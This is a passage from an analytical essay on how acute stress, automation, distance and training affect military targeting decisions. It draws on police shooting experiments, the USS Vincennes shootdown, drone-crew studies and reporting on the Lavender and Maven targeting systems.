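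Larger and more realistic studies have had results similar to those of the cannon experiments. In Baldwin, Bennell and colleagues' *A Reasonable Officer* (2021), 122 officers went through a lethal-force scenario. Murray and colleagues report that 27% of them made at least one lethal-force mistake, and that mistakes were more common when stress was higher. *Effects of threat, trait anxiety and state anxiety on police officers' actions* (Renden, Landman and colleagues, 2017) found that more anxious officers communicated worse during arrests and used less proportionate force. In both studies, though, struggling with the task may have caused some of the anxiety.

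The police studies are better evidence about a soldier at a checkpoint than about the officer approving an air strike from an operations room. She isn't protecting her own body, and she has ninety seconds where the police had less than one. One experiment suggests that the difference matters. In *Effects of threat on police officers' shooting behavior*, a suspect approached police officers with either a plastic knife or a more threatening electrical one. The electrical knife made them shoot earlier when they actually fired, but not when they only said when they would fire. An approver who speaks an order or presses a button may be closer to the police who only said when they would fire.

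### The USS Vincennes

The crew of the USS Vincennes were somewhere between the two, because they were in a dimly lit room full of screens on a ship in battle. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner on its way to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board.

The official inquiry, the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), could compare the crew's memories with tapes from the ship's Aegis combat system, which recorded what each console displayed, second by second. The airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's air force also used, and climbed steadily inside a civilian air corridor. Its transponder, which answers radio queries with an identifying code, gave a civilian one.

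Soon after the airliner took off, an operator briefly picked up a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The code may have come from an aircraft on the ground, because the operator had pointed his equipment at the airfield and it kept querying that area after the airliner had moved away. He announced an F-14, and the crew entered that identification into the system. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, but nobody else questioned the identification.

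The ship warned the aircraft repeatedly and got no reply. Meanwhile, one of the ship's two guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots tilted the deck. The captain, Will Rogers, had told his superiors that he would fire at 20 nautical miles. At that distance his air defence adviser asked to fire, but Rogers held off because he had no sign of a fighter's electronic emissions.

In the last minute, the petty officer who relayed information about contacts reported, shouting by the end, that the aircraft was descending towards the ship and speeding up. His own console showed the aircraft climbing. The adviser could have checked the altitude on the console in front of him, but passed on the report without looking. He later testified that data "doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he considered reliable. Rogers was watching the gunboats on large screens that couldn't show altitude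 in real time. He fired two missiles, which hit the airliner at about 13,500 feet.

The inquiry's account is more complicated than those of Heller and of Kahn and colleagues, who see this as a case of people trusting a machine too little. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in his review of the inquiry that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft. It correctly displayed the altitude and the civilian code, and people had to interpret them. The crew also relied on the label "F-14" in their computer, although a person had entered it.

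The tapes and the testimony differed so much that the head of the inquiry, Rear Admiral William Fogarty, asked for a psychiatrist and a physiologist. The two specialists suggested that the petty officer, sure that he was watching an F-14 attack, may have rejected readings that didn't fit, the scenario fulfilment that Arkin describes. General George Crist, who reviewed the inquiry as head of US Central Command, thought a combination of fatigue, combat, stress and tension was the most reasonable explanation for the false reports. Fogarty himself thought stress may have played a major part, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*.

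This diagnosis is plausible, but nobody measured the crew's stress, and the specialists arrived after the hearings had closed. The timing does fit, since gunboats had fired on the ship's helicopter about forty minutes before the missile launch, long enough for cortisol to rise. But the same conditions affected everyone in the room, including the captain, who waited when his adviser wanted to fire.

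The reviewers also disagreed about whether the false reports changed the outcome. Crist thought the last one "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it unlikely that any single piece of information would have settled the matter. He reasoned that the aircraft was heading for the ship, hadn't answered any warnings and could have attacked from its true altitude. If Crowe was right, a calm crew with an accurate altitude might still have shot down the airliner. To avoid doing so, the crew would have needed more time or another way to find out who was on board.

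### The Navy's research on stress

Crist recommended that the Navy study the effects of stress on operations in modern warships and include stress and overload in its battle simulations. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that Defence Secretary Frank Carlucci also promised changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators.

The research programme that followed, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), ran for most of the 1990s. Its main results appeared in *Making Decisions Under Stress* (1998), edited by Janis Cannon-Bowers and Eduardo Salas, two psychologists who worked on the programme. The researchers found that experienced naval officers usually recognised a contact as a familiar type and responded accordingly, and seldom compared options. When the evidence was confusing, they put together a story to explain it.

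This is a sensible way to work when there is little time, but people can make almost any evidence fit a good story. Once the Vincennes crew believed the aircraft was an F-14, they took its silence as a sign of hostility, although an airliner's pilots might not have been listening to that frequency. Cohen, Freeman and Thompson, who wrote a chapter of the collection, taught officers to look for evidence that conflicted with their story, then to imagine that the story was false and explain how that could be. In simulated scenarios, the trained officers noticed more conflicting evidence and thought of more alternatives.

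Other TADMUS researchers found that the teams that coped best with pressure talked less, because members passed on information their colleagues would need before being asked. The programme also produced an experimental display that set out the evidence for and against each assessment of a contact.

Most of this work dealt with what people knew and how they shared it, and much less dealt with calming them down. It also took place in simulators, where participants had too much to do and too little time but were in no danger. TADMUS is therefore better evidence about workload and time pressure than about fear.

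### When stress helps

*Stress Levels Escalate When Repeatedly Performing Tasks Involving Threats* summarises a common view among researchers that moderate stress can heighten awareness and improve performance, while higher levels impair decisions and contribute to friendly fire. *A Reasonable Officer* similarly says that too much or too little arousal can cause failures. The calmest person therefore does not always decide best, since an approver who feels nothing at the end of a long, quiet shift may miss the school bus outside the building.

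Landman and colleagues found that experience in the arrest unit protected performance under pressure more than personality did. Li and Cui report that the unit's members were hardly more anxious when someone shot back, and that their accuracy stayed at about 81%. It's unclear whether staying calm helped them perform well or knowing what to do kept them calm.

*Target size, self-efficacy, and stress as determinants of precision* gives a hit rate for New York police of 30% when nobody returned fire and 18% when they were under attack. These weren't controlled conditions, and officers under attack may also be shooting at harder targets. The paper also describes an apparent exception, Gregory Stevens, a police officer in Texas who used a pistol to stop two attackers with assault rifles within about 15 seconds in 2015.

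The argument also has a moral version, in which unease is valuable because it makes people hesitate before they kill. Colonel Campbell's refusal to fire on the tanks in Somalia seems to be an example, since someone who felt no discomfort might have obeyed the order.

In the cannon experiments, anxious officers shot more unarmed people, which seems to contradict this. But those officers were afraid of being hit. Someone who is afraid of killing a child has a reason to wait, and the experiments didn't test that fear. An approver far from the fighting may feel pressure both to fire and to wait, because the patrol could die if she waits and a family could die if she fires. Her heart rate wouldn't show which danger was worrying her. Removing all her distress might remove either a bias towards firing or her main reason to look again.

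Someone who fears killing the wrong people can still miss an error. In Ramos (2026), *We Shot the Wrong People*, a former US Army Ranger officer describes a mistake he made in the mountains of Afghanistan in August 2009. His platoon was twenty hours into a firefight and had already taken casualties. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they fired on the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, one by a ricochet that nearly blinded him.

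Ramos was very likely exhausted and under acute stress, but we can't tell from his account whether either caused the error. Unlike the adviser on the Vincennes, he had no console that contradicted what people were telling him, so a rested and calm commander with the same three reports might have given the same order. The reports may also have been less independent than they looked, since men who have just heard that the enemy is approaching tend to interpret movement as the enemy.

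Ramos thinks AI might have helped by combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions. But he argues that a human must make the decision in close combat, where people have to interpret intentions and context that software reduces to patterns. This is an unusual position for someone whose own judgement failed so badly, and the case doesn't prove him right. The case suggests that an approver under stress could benefit from software that flags evidence against her judgement.

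### Does stress increase reliance on machines?

If stress narrows attention and favours routine, a stressed officer might be more likely to accept the software's answer. The display gives her a ready-made option, so if she stops looking for alternatives early, she will probably choose that one. Bode makes a similar claim about deference to machines in war. But there is little direct evidence. The experiments on time limits and tiredness tested different conditions, and none of the studies of AI advice described earlier measured whether fear made people follow wrong advice more often.

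The closest evidence concerns written rules. Butler and colleagues put 43 British fire commanders through two simulated emergencies. In one, five children had fallen into a sinkhole, and official guidance allowed the commanders to depart from standard procedure to save them. The other was a contained fire in a block of flats, where the guidance did not allow them to depart from procedure. The sinkhole caused more acute stress, according to blood tests and the commanders' own ratings. Only 10 of the 43 departed from procedure at the sinkhole, compared with 23 at the fire, where they should have followed it.

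This is consistent with stress making people cling to rules, but the two emergencies differed in other ways. Departing from procedure at the sinkhole meant lowering a firefighter into a hole with equipment that couldn't lift him out again, and a calm commander might also have refused. Butler and colleagues didn't vary the stress while keeping the emergency the same, so they can't separate its effect from the commanders' judgement of the risk.

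Even if stress pushes people towards routine, the result would depend on the routine. An officer who has approved hundreds of labels without checking them will probably approve the next one, while an officer who has always phoned an analyst first may still do that under stress. The adviser on the Vincennes habitually trusted his crewmates, and he relied on them while his own console showed the correct altitude. Stress may have made him depend more on a source he already trusted, in this case other people.

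A proper test would give trained personnel the same right and wrong advice, from both people and machines, with and without a threat such as the shootback cannon. Without such results, it is risky to assume that software will make up for the effects of stress. *Enhancement of modern defense capabilities by convergence of cognitive neuroscience* (Cosic, Kuljanac and Palermo, 2026), a conceptual paper with no new data, proposes AI that would support military decisions under stress, time pressure and overload while leaving the judgement to people. Such a system could draw attention to an altitude reading that everyone had missed, but it could also give a stressed officer one more answer when she is least able to check it.

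## Can stress be taken out of combat, and would decisions be safer?

If stress makes it harder for the officer to question the label on her screen, one remedy would be to remove the stress. Several things could be causing it, though, and a method that deals with one may leave the rest alone:

- danger to herself, which she doesn't face in the operations room, although the patrol near the building does
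- time pressure from the ninety-second countdown
- information load from other nominations, radio calls and messages that arrive at the same time
- uncertainty about what people use the building for
- fatigue, which leaves her less able to meet the same demands
- the gravity of killing people

The table shows roughly what each proposed method does to these sources.

| Method | Mainly reduces | Leaves | May add |
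|---|---|---|---|
| Automating more of the task | Information load, and time pressure if the number of cases stays the same | Danger, uncertainty about the target, the gravity of killing | Responsibility for choices the person didn't make |
| Moving people away from the fighting | Danger to oneself | The other five | Shift work, long hours, a close view of the dead |
| Training under stress | The person's reaction, and uncertainty about what to do | Every outside pressure | Misplaced confidence |
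| Stimulant drugs | Fatigue | The other five | Impaired judgement, addiction |
| Brain-computer interfaces (mostly proposals) | Information load, feelings of anxiety | Danger, uncertainty about the target | Influences the user can't detect |

### Handing more of the work to machines

Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022), in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, measured people's stress as machines took over more of a task. The 41 participants, mostly young and with little or no drone experience, each supervised four simulated drones searching desert roads for soldiers. Nobody fired at anything. Participants had to make sure that each soldier ended up marked as friendly, enemy or neutral, and then choose a road with no enemies on it for a supply convoy. Everyone did four five-minute missions, one at each level of autonomy, in varying order:

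1. Manual: the drones photographed soldiers, and the person classified them.
2. Advice: the person also saw a drone's opinion, but still had to select the category.
3. Consent: the drone had already selected a category, and the person confirmed or changed it.
4. Veto: the drone classified the soldier and filed the result, and the person could reopen it and change it.

In each mission, the drones overlooked two soldiers. In all but the manual missions, they also mislabelled two.

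| | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distress score | 10.12 | 10.58 | 7.43 | 8.04 |
| Workload score | 61.17 | 60.78 | 54.04 | 52.56 |
| Soldiers correctly identified | 84.27% | 85.00% | 89.10% | 88.54% |
| People who chose a wrong road | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Automation reduced stress, but nearly all of the reduction occurred between the advice and consent conditions. Participants had the drone's assessment in both, and the only difference was whether the software had already filled in the answer. The relief could have come simply from fewer clicks, or from no longer having to commit to a classification of their own.

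Workload was slightly lower under veto than under consent, but distress was 0.61 points higher. Rebensky and colleagues suggest that participants were uneasy about answering for the drones' choices, and some did complain about having no control. This is plausible, but the difference in distress wasn't statistically significant, so it may be chance. Participants also corrected the fewest wrong labels under veto. Rebensky and colleagues report no significance test for this and are inconsistent about whether advice or consent did best, but veto came last in either case.

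Rebensky and colleagues suggest that consent may suit surveillance and advice may suit missile strikes. Advice had the highest distress score of the four conditions, so an army that followed this suggestion would give up the whole reduction in stress. Giving it up could be justified if having to choose a category makes people look more carefully, but the experiment doesn't establish this. The experiment also involved no danger or killing, and the researchers excluded six people whose trust in the drones was far from average, even though they might have been the most interesting participants.

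Kahn argues more broadly for reducing the load on decision-makers. She says that a rule requiring a human in the loop can add to the strain on people already under stress, and so increase the risk of accidents. Early pilots had to work constantly to keep an aircraft stable, until hydraulics and autopilots let them supervise instead. In her view, software could similarly handle technical details while military staff spend more time on larger questions, such as whether an operation complies with the law of war.

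This argument is convincing when a machine can take over a whole task, as the flight computer does in a carrier launch. It is less clear for an approver, who still has to decide after the software has done the preparation. If her approval is a formality, requiring it adds stress and protects nobody. But if she is supposed to catch mistakes, the software may remove some of the reading she needs to catch them. She shouldn't have to switch between six windows to find a photograph, but she does need to study it. Kahn doesn't offer data on whether a lighter load has prevented mistaken strikes.

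### When people relieve the pressure themselves

An overloaded approver may also find her own ways to cope. Hill and Gerras, who teach at the US Army War College, compare her to Lucy in a scene from the sitcom *I Love Lucy*. Lucy and her friend Ethel must wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt that keeps getting faster. They fall behind and start hiding chocolates in their mouths, clothes and hats. The supervisor sees that no unwrapped chocolates have got through and orders the belt to go faster.

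Hill and Gerras expect something similar when AI-enabled systems demand decisions faster than people can make them. The approver could ask for help, but her colleagues would be just as busy. She could give up, but military culture discourages that. So she would probably improvise, and they describe three ways in which she might do it:

- She might bundle decisions, approving one large package instead of considering each target in it.
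- She might defer to the software and skip the checks that the procedure requires.
- She might change the settings without permission, for instance to show less detail or to let the software handle more cases by itself.

All of these would make her shift less stressful, but they would also transfer decisions to the software while the records still showed a human approving each strike. She might not admit this even to herself. Hill and Gerras point out that people feel discomfort when what they do conflicts with what they believe (*cognitive dissonance*), and that they can resolve the conflict by changing the belief. An officer who believes she checks every target, but no longer has time to, may come to count a glance as a check.

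The essay is a forecast, and apart from two remarks by Israeli users of Lavender it offers little evidence of how often people do these things. Hill and Gerras conclude that human approval will fail in high-intensity war and that machines with the power to make lethal decisions are probably inevitable. That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that nobody can slow the flow of targets needing approval. An air defence crew can't slow incoming missiles, but an army that sends an approver eighty nominations in a shift could send her twenty.

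### Who sets the pace

An army may not want to send fewer targets. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* quotes an unnamed former senior US military official who worked on deploying AI in combat. The official says that about two weeks into a conflict, when a force has worked through its prepared target list, commanders begin to demand new targets and want to know how fast staff can generate them. One of the Lavender users whom Hill and Gerras quoted said that with the system "the targets never end."

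Suppose the officer reviews 30 nominations a day at ten minutes each, which takes five hours. New software sorts the footage so that she needs only two minutes for each, which frees four hours. If her commander then sends her 150 nominations a day, she works five hours again and is probably no calmer than before. If 10% of nominations are wrong and she still catches 70% of the errors, she now approves between four and five wrong strikes a day instead of about one.

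The commander could instead reserve the spare hours for checking, and striking more targets might shorten the war if they are the right ones. But faster software won't make the officer's work less stressful unless someone prevents new work from filling the time it saves.

The enemy also influences the pace and has every reason to make it unbearable. German dive-bombers in the Second World War carried sirens to frighten the people below. Russia has sent cheap decoy drones at Ukraine along with armed ones, which gives defenders more objects to identify in the same few minutes. If an army's procedures work only when its approvers are calm, an enemy can defeat those procedures by attacking the approvers, flooding their screens or threatening the troops who depend on them. An army can shelter its operations rooms and hire more staff, but it can't stop the enemy from trying. Its own software may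 put similar pressure on the enemy's approvers by forcing them to decide faster.

### Drone crews and the effects of distance

Crews who fly armed drones from bases in the United States provide something close to a natural test of combat without personal danger. Chappelle, McDonald and colleagues (2014), in *Symptoms of Psychological Distress and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder*, surveyed 1,094 US Air Force crew members, about half of those they asked. The main sources of stress the crews reported were too few staff, extra administrative duties, rotating shifts and long hours. A survey from 2010 found similar sources, along with badly designed workstations and the strain of balancing family life with the job.

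Distance had therefore removed one source of stress but added others. A crew that commutes to the war can fight every day for years, and Chappelle and colleagues report that growing demand for drones led to longer hours and more shift changes. This gives reason to worry that any relief from AI will also turn into more work.

About 11% of the crew members reported high levels of distress, and 1.57% had scores that the researchers considered a sign of high risk for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). In *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms*, Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues (2014) seem to have used nearly the same responses, but they counted everyone whose pattern of symptoms met the diagnostic criteria and got 4.3%. The rate depends a lot on the scoring, but by either method it is lower than the 10–18% they give for troops returning from deployment.

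A much larger study used medical records, which don't depend on who chooses to answer a survey. Nelson, Wilson and Kurina (2022), in *Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Among U.S. Army Drone Operators*, followed 678,548 enlisted soldiers, including 2,856 drone operators, between 2012 and 2014. After adjusting for factors such as age, length of service and recent combat, the operators were 34% less likely than the other soldiers to be diagnosed with PTSD over a given period.

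This result is reassuring, but it doesn't isolate the effect of distance. The comparison group included soldiers in every other enlisted job, many of whom never saw combat, and many Army drones are unarmed and used for reconnaissance. The operators were also less likely to have been screened for PTSD. Among soldiers who were screened, the operators' adjusted scores were about the same as everyone else's.

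Intelligence analysts may be worse off than drone pilots, and their work is closer to the officer's. Tennies (2019) writes that almost a quarter of the analysts supporting remote operations suffer mental health injuries, a broader category than PTSD.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns lasting distress rather than acute stress. Either can occur without the other. A drone pilot could, for example, be terrified of making a mistake during a strike but have no lasting distress. The surveys support the idea that distance protects crews from some lasting harm, but they don't measure whether it made their decisions more accurate.

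### Would autonomous weapons spare people the burden?

Handing the decision to a machine might relieve soldiers of whatever burden distance leaves. Paul Scharre, who writes about autonomous weapons, says that fewer soldiers would presumably suffer moral injury if machines did the killing, though he doesn't clearly endorse using them. Moral injury is the damage people suffer when they do, witness or fail to prevent something that violates their deepest moral beliefs. It involves guilt and shame, whereas PTSD has more to do with fear. Other writers, including the philosopher Massimiliano Cappuccio, go further and argue that sparing soldiers this harm makes using the machines an ethical imperative.

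Alexander (2025), in *Conscientious Centaurs*, disputes the assumption behind both views, which is that people won't feel responsible for what the machine does. Alexander, a US Navy officer, has several reasons for thinking they will:

- A company commander feels responsible when one of her marines commits a crime, although she didn't choose the act and couldn't control it.
- Bomb disposal teams in Iraq and Afghanistan gave their robots names, mourned them when they were destroyed and occasionally risked their lives to protect them. People who feel this close to a machine may also feel implicated in what it does.
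- In a well-known example by the philosopher Bernard Williams, a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. We expect him to feel terrible anyway, and would think less of him if he didn't.

Alexander also cites Jai Galliott's suggestion that losing control over a lethal decision could itself cause moral injury. The participants who disliked the veto condition may have felt a very mild version of this, even though their drones weren't killing anyone.

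The lorry driver seems the most useful comparison because it explains why someone could feel guilty without being at fault. But he was at the wheel and saw the child. A person who launched an autonomous weapon a week ago and never learned whom it hit may feel nothing. Alexander acknowledges that no research yet exists on people who operate such weapons, so his argument shows only that the protection isn't guaranteed. His case is stronger for decision support systems, since the officer presses the button herself.

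Braun's essay *Moral injury in modern warfare* (2026), based partly on clinical work in military psychiatry, takes a position between these two. Braun thinks technology and fragmented chains of responsibility don't create moral injury on their own, but do change how people experience their responsibility.

### How much of the burden comes from understanding?

Some of an approver's stress may come from understanding what she is doing. If that unease makes people hesitate before they kill, it may be worth keeping. People often assume that this kind of stress exists, without offering evidence. If it does, drone crews, who are in no danger themselves, should suffer more when they feel responsible for a death.

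Some evidence links feeling responsible for injury or death to PTSD in military personnel. *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* (Chappelle and colleagues, 2019) covers 715 Air Force drone personnel who had witnessed at least one traumatic event in real time. Those who had felt they shared responsibility for bystanders' injuries or deaths in more events were more likely to meet the criteria for PTSD, whether or not anyone had foreseen the risk to the bystanders. The paper also cites a study of more than 2,700 US soldiers by Maguen and colleagues, which linked feeling responsible for killing to PTSD symptoms.

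But the 2019 study doesn't isolate the effect of understanding very well. Watching enemy forces kill civilians also predicted symptoms, even though the crews had no part in those deaths, so some of the harm seems to come from seeing terrible things. Working more than 50 hours a week predicted symptoms too. The direction of cause is also uncertain. Self-blame is one of the symptoms on the questionnaire, so people may feel responsible because they are ill, as well as the other way round.

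In surveys about what they find stressful, crews put understaffing and shift work at the top. This is evidence against the claim that most of their stress comes from killing. Crews may prefer complaining about rotas to talking about killing, but that is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Some of the stress probably does come from understanding what they are doing, especially after bystanders die, but a large part comes from ordinary bad working conditions.

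It is also unclear whether this kind of burden improves decisions. The studies show that people who feel responsible may suffer for it, but not that they were more careful beforehand. To test this, an experiment would have to compare approvers who know a lot about the people in the building with approvers who know little, and count the mistakes each group catches.

One result suggests that automation could reduce stress in a way that makes decisions worse. Hill and Gerras describe research by Shane Schweitzer and others in which people evaluated job applicants. Participants judged an applicant less capable of complex thoughts and emotions when they believed an algorithm, rather than a human analyst, had selected that person. If the same thing happens with targets, the officer might feel calmer about a strike because the people in the building seem less real to her. Her distress score would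 improve, but she would be worse at judging whether the strike was worth their lives.

### Drugs and brain-computer interfaces

Armed forces have long used drugs to keep aircrews alert. Enemark writes in *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* that the Royal Air Force issued Benzedrine, an amphetamine, during the Second World War. The US Air Force authorised a similar drug in Vietnam and in the 1991 Gulf War. It later switched to modafinil, which also promotes alertness, because of concerns that amphetamines could impair judgement and cause addiction.

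These drugs treat fatigue and were not meant to calm anyone. Jessica Wolfendale, whom Enemark cites, worries that some performance-enhancing drugs could leave soldiers dissociated, so that they commit atrocities without being fully aware of what they are doing. Sleep and proper meals also help people notice threats and make decisions, and they raise fewer objections.

Brain-computer interfaces, a more ambitious approach, read signals from the brain through a surgical implant or sensors on the scalp, and some also send signals back. Enemark considers them for pilots who, while flying in combat, might have to supervise up to five "loyal wingmen", armed drones that fly alongside a crewed jet. An interface might let the pilot take in the drones' data faster and stop an attack on a civilian aircraft sooner than by pressing a switch. This is still speculative, and sensors outside the skull currently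 pick up much weaker signals than implants do.

Kamienski, in *When the Military Brain Merges with an AI-Neural Interface*, describes a version aimed more directly at stress, in which software would detect overload or anxiety in a soldier's brain signals and then stimulate the brain to correct it. Doctors already use implants that work roughly like this to treat epilepsy and Parkinson's disease. The US Air Force has worked with the company Neurable on headphones that track attention, but these only monitor the brain.

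Both writers raise concerns about consent, because soldiers may not feel free to refuse an experiment that their superiors want, or to leave it later. Kamienski adds that even a soldier who freely consents to the device can't know what it is doing to her from moment to moment. People can usually feel the effects of caffeine, but the device would work below the level of awareness.

The objections about control seem even more serious for someone approving a strike. Enemark fears that a pilot whose brain receives data directly from an AI could stop experiencing its conclusions as separate from her own, and then the idea of overriding them would no longer make sense to her. She would feel in charge while depending fully on the AI. An interface that reduces anxiety has a related problem. The officer may be anxious because of the countdown, or because something about the roof looks wrong and she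 hasn't yet worked out what. The device might detect the same anxiety in both cases, and could then suppress the only warning she had.

A less invasive proposal has a similar drawback. Enemark reports plans to put sensors in the pilot's helmet on the British-led Tempest fighter, so that AI can take over if the pilot passes out or becomes overwhelmed by stress. This could save an unconscious pilot's life. But if the AI also took over decisions about whom to attack, it would be in control whenever the pressure was greatest, and an enemy could learn to exploit that.

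### Training people to act under stress

Trainers assume that operators will be under stress. *Making Decisions Under Stress*, the book that came out of the US Navy's research after the Vincennes disaster, includes a method called stress exposure training. Trainees first learn how stress affects the body and thinking. They then practise coping skills, such as controlling their attention, and finally do the task while instructors gradually add noise, time limits or other pressures.

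A 1996 review of 37 studies by Saunders, Driskell and colleagues found that a closely related method, stress inoculation training, reduced anxiety and improved performance under stress. Few of those studies resembled combat. *Training with anxiety*, a 2011 study by Nieuwenhuys and Oudejans, was a more direct test with 27 police officers. Some practised shooting at an opponent who fired coloured soap cartridges back, and the others practised without that threat. Before the training, return fire made both groups less accurate. Afterwards, it no longer reduced the accuracy of the officers who had practised under fire, and the benefit was still present four months later.

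Those results concern aim, which is a different skill from deciding whether to shoot. *Persistence of threat-induced errors in police officers' shooting decisions*, the experiment with 57 officers that found more mistaken shootings under threat, also tested whether practice could prevent them, but the mistakes persisted. So practice under pressure may help people carry out a decision without making them much better at choosing the right one.

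Cohen's training, which taught naval officers to look for evidence against their own interpretation of events, is more promising for improving judgement, but nobody in those simulators was in danger. Ideally, officers would rehearse with a countdown, simulated casualty reports on the radio and labels that are sometimes wrong, and trainers would record whether they still catch the wrong labels. Otherwise the training might make them more confident without making them more accurate.

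### Reduce it, train for it or design for it?

Reducing stress makes the most sense when it comes from working conditions that the army controls. Drone crews complained mainly about hours, shifts and staffing, and fixing those does not reduce anyone's understanding of a target. The same is true of improving clumsy screens and limiting target nominations to a number that a person can read. The case for reducing the stress that comes from the gravity of killing is much weaker, because the methods tend to make the approver less aware of the people affected or less involved in the decision.

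Training helps people keep using a skill when they are afraid, but there is little evidence so far that it stops them from shooting the wrong person.

Designing for stressed people means arranging the work so that a good decision doesn't depend on their being calm. On the Vincennes, large screens that showed the aircraft's altitude would have given Captain Rogers the correct reading however frightened his crew were. An army could also have a strike cancel automatically unless someone approves it in time, or let a second person stop it from somewhere away from the immediate pressure. The drone experiment gives this approach some support, since a small change to the screen coincided with lower distress and better identification.

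The evidence favours combining this kind of design with shorter hours and fewer cases, with training as a supplement. That evidence is not strong, because none of these studies counted wrongful strikes. Design does have a practical advantage over keeping operators calm, since an altitude reading stays on the screen when the enemy starts shooting, while the operator's calm may not last.

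## What happened when AI helped choose targets in Gaza and Iran?

Recent wars fought with targeting software offer more direct evidence than the experiments, but that evidence is patchy. Armed forces keep most strike records secret, and soldiers and officials often speak to journalists only anonymously. News outlets also repeat one another's reporting, so several articles about the same error may all rely on the same few people.

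### Lavender in Gaza

Most public information about Lavender comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to the journalist Yuval Abraham. He published their accounts in April 2024 in two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, and shared them with The Guardian.

The officers said Lavender gave nearly everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The army had trained it on data about known members, and it looked for people with similar features, such as changing phones often. Commanders set the score above which someone could become a target, and they could lengthen the list by lowering it. At one point the list contained about 37,000 people.

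According to the officers, staff checked several hundred randomly chosen names by hand and found that about 90% belonged to one of the groups. About two weeks into the war, the army began letting staff accept the list without examining the data behind each name. If the 10% error rate held for all 37,000 people, the list wrongly included about 3,700. The true number could be higher, because a lower threshold lets in people with weaker links to the groups. The officers said the people Lavender listed by mistake included police officers, civil defence workers, relatives of militants and people who shared a militant's name.

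One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and checked dozens a day. The check was mainly meant to confirm that the target was a man, because the armed wings had no women. It uses evidence besides the software's score, but it misses every man the software wrongly flagged. As a made-up example, suppose 100 of 1,000 names are wrong and 10 of those 100 are women. The check removes the 10 women and leaves 90 errors among 990 names, so the error rate falls only from 10% to about 9%.

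The Israeli military denied that it uses AI to identify militants or predict whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. The denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, in which the head of the AI centre at Israel's signals intelligence unit described using machine learning to find Hamas missile commanders during the fighting in 2021.

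Both sides agree that Lavender exists and holds data about suspected militants, but the claims about the threshold, the 37,000 names, the 10% error rate and the 20-second checks come from the unnamed officers. Both accounts of the checks could be partly true, since an army can require independent examination and its staff can skip it, as Hill and Gerras expect overloaded approvers to do.

The 20 seconds may also not have been the whole check, since the figure comes from one officer describing one stage. Someone still had to find the man, estimate how many civilians were near him and choose a weapon, and a person at one of those stages may have checked him more carefully. But those stages deal with where and how to strike, so they might not have revealed that he was a civil defence worker. Records of how many names the reviewers rejected, and why, would help settle this, but the Israeli military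 hasn't published any.

Another officer told The Guardian that everyone in his unit had lost people in the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. "The machine did it coldly," he said. "And that made it easier." This is a rare first-hand statement that targeting software made killing less of a burden. But feeling less burdened gave him no information about the people on the list. An officer with only a man's name, a score and 20 seconds would have had no way to notice that the man was a militant's cousin, however calm he felt, though even a grieving officer might have noticed by checking the phone records.

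### Maven in Somalia and Syria

The name "Maven" refers both to Project Maven, the Pentagon's image-recognition programme, and to the Maven Smart System, a product made by the US company Palantir. The system combines information from many sources, and military staff can use it to plan strikes.

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) is an investigation of the programme's early years for Airwars, a group that records civilian harm. Drawing on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, it reports that US forces introduced Maven's image recognition in December 2017 in Iraq and Syria, and at Baledogle Airbase in Somalia. Developers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. Shabibi reports that civilian harm in Somalia increased after Maven was introduced, and finds no evidence that the software reduced it.

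This finding counts against confident claims that AI has already made strikes safer for civilians, but it doesn't show that Maven caused the increase. The Pentagon keeps secret how many of its strikes Maven assisted, so outside researchers can compare the periods before and after its arrival, but not strikes with and without it. At about the same time, in March 2017, President Trump loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia, and US forces then carried out many more of them. More strikes would probably have killed more civilians even if the software had made each strike a little safer.

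Shabibi also describes one attack in more detail, from a 2019 raid by US special forces on the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of their surveillance was focused on the compound, but Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that the people watching had missed. The ground commander called in an attack on it. The survivor, a farm labourer called Barakat, said he and two friends were on their way home from work at an olive press. His friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

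If Barakat's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and people misjudged what it was. The commander was in one of the most dangerous raids of the decade, and acute stress could easily have made him more likely to see a threat. A calmer commander might have waited another minute to see where the vehicle was going, but would still have needed some sign that the men inside were civilians. No public information shows what the actual commander could see or how long he had.

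### Maven on the first day of the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, used the Maven Smart System to help plan its strikes. Most of what is publicly known about this planning comes from a Bloomberg investigation based on unnamed officials, which the Los Angeles Times published as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). According to the investigation, Maven combines more than 150 data inputs, and staff used it to complete in minutes much of the target-list work that had taken hours in earlier conflicts.

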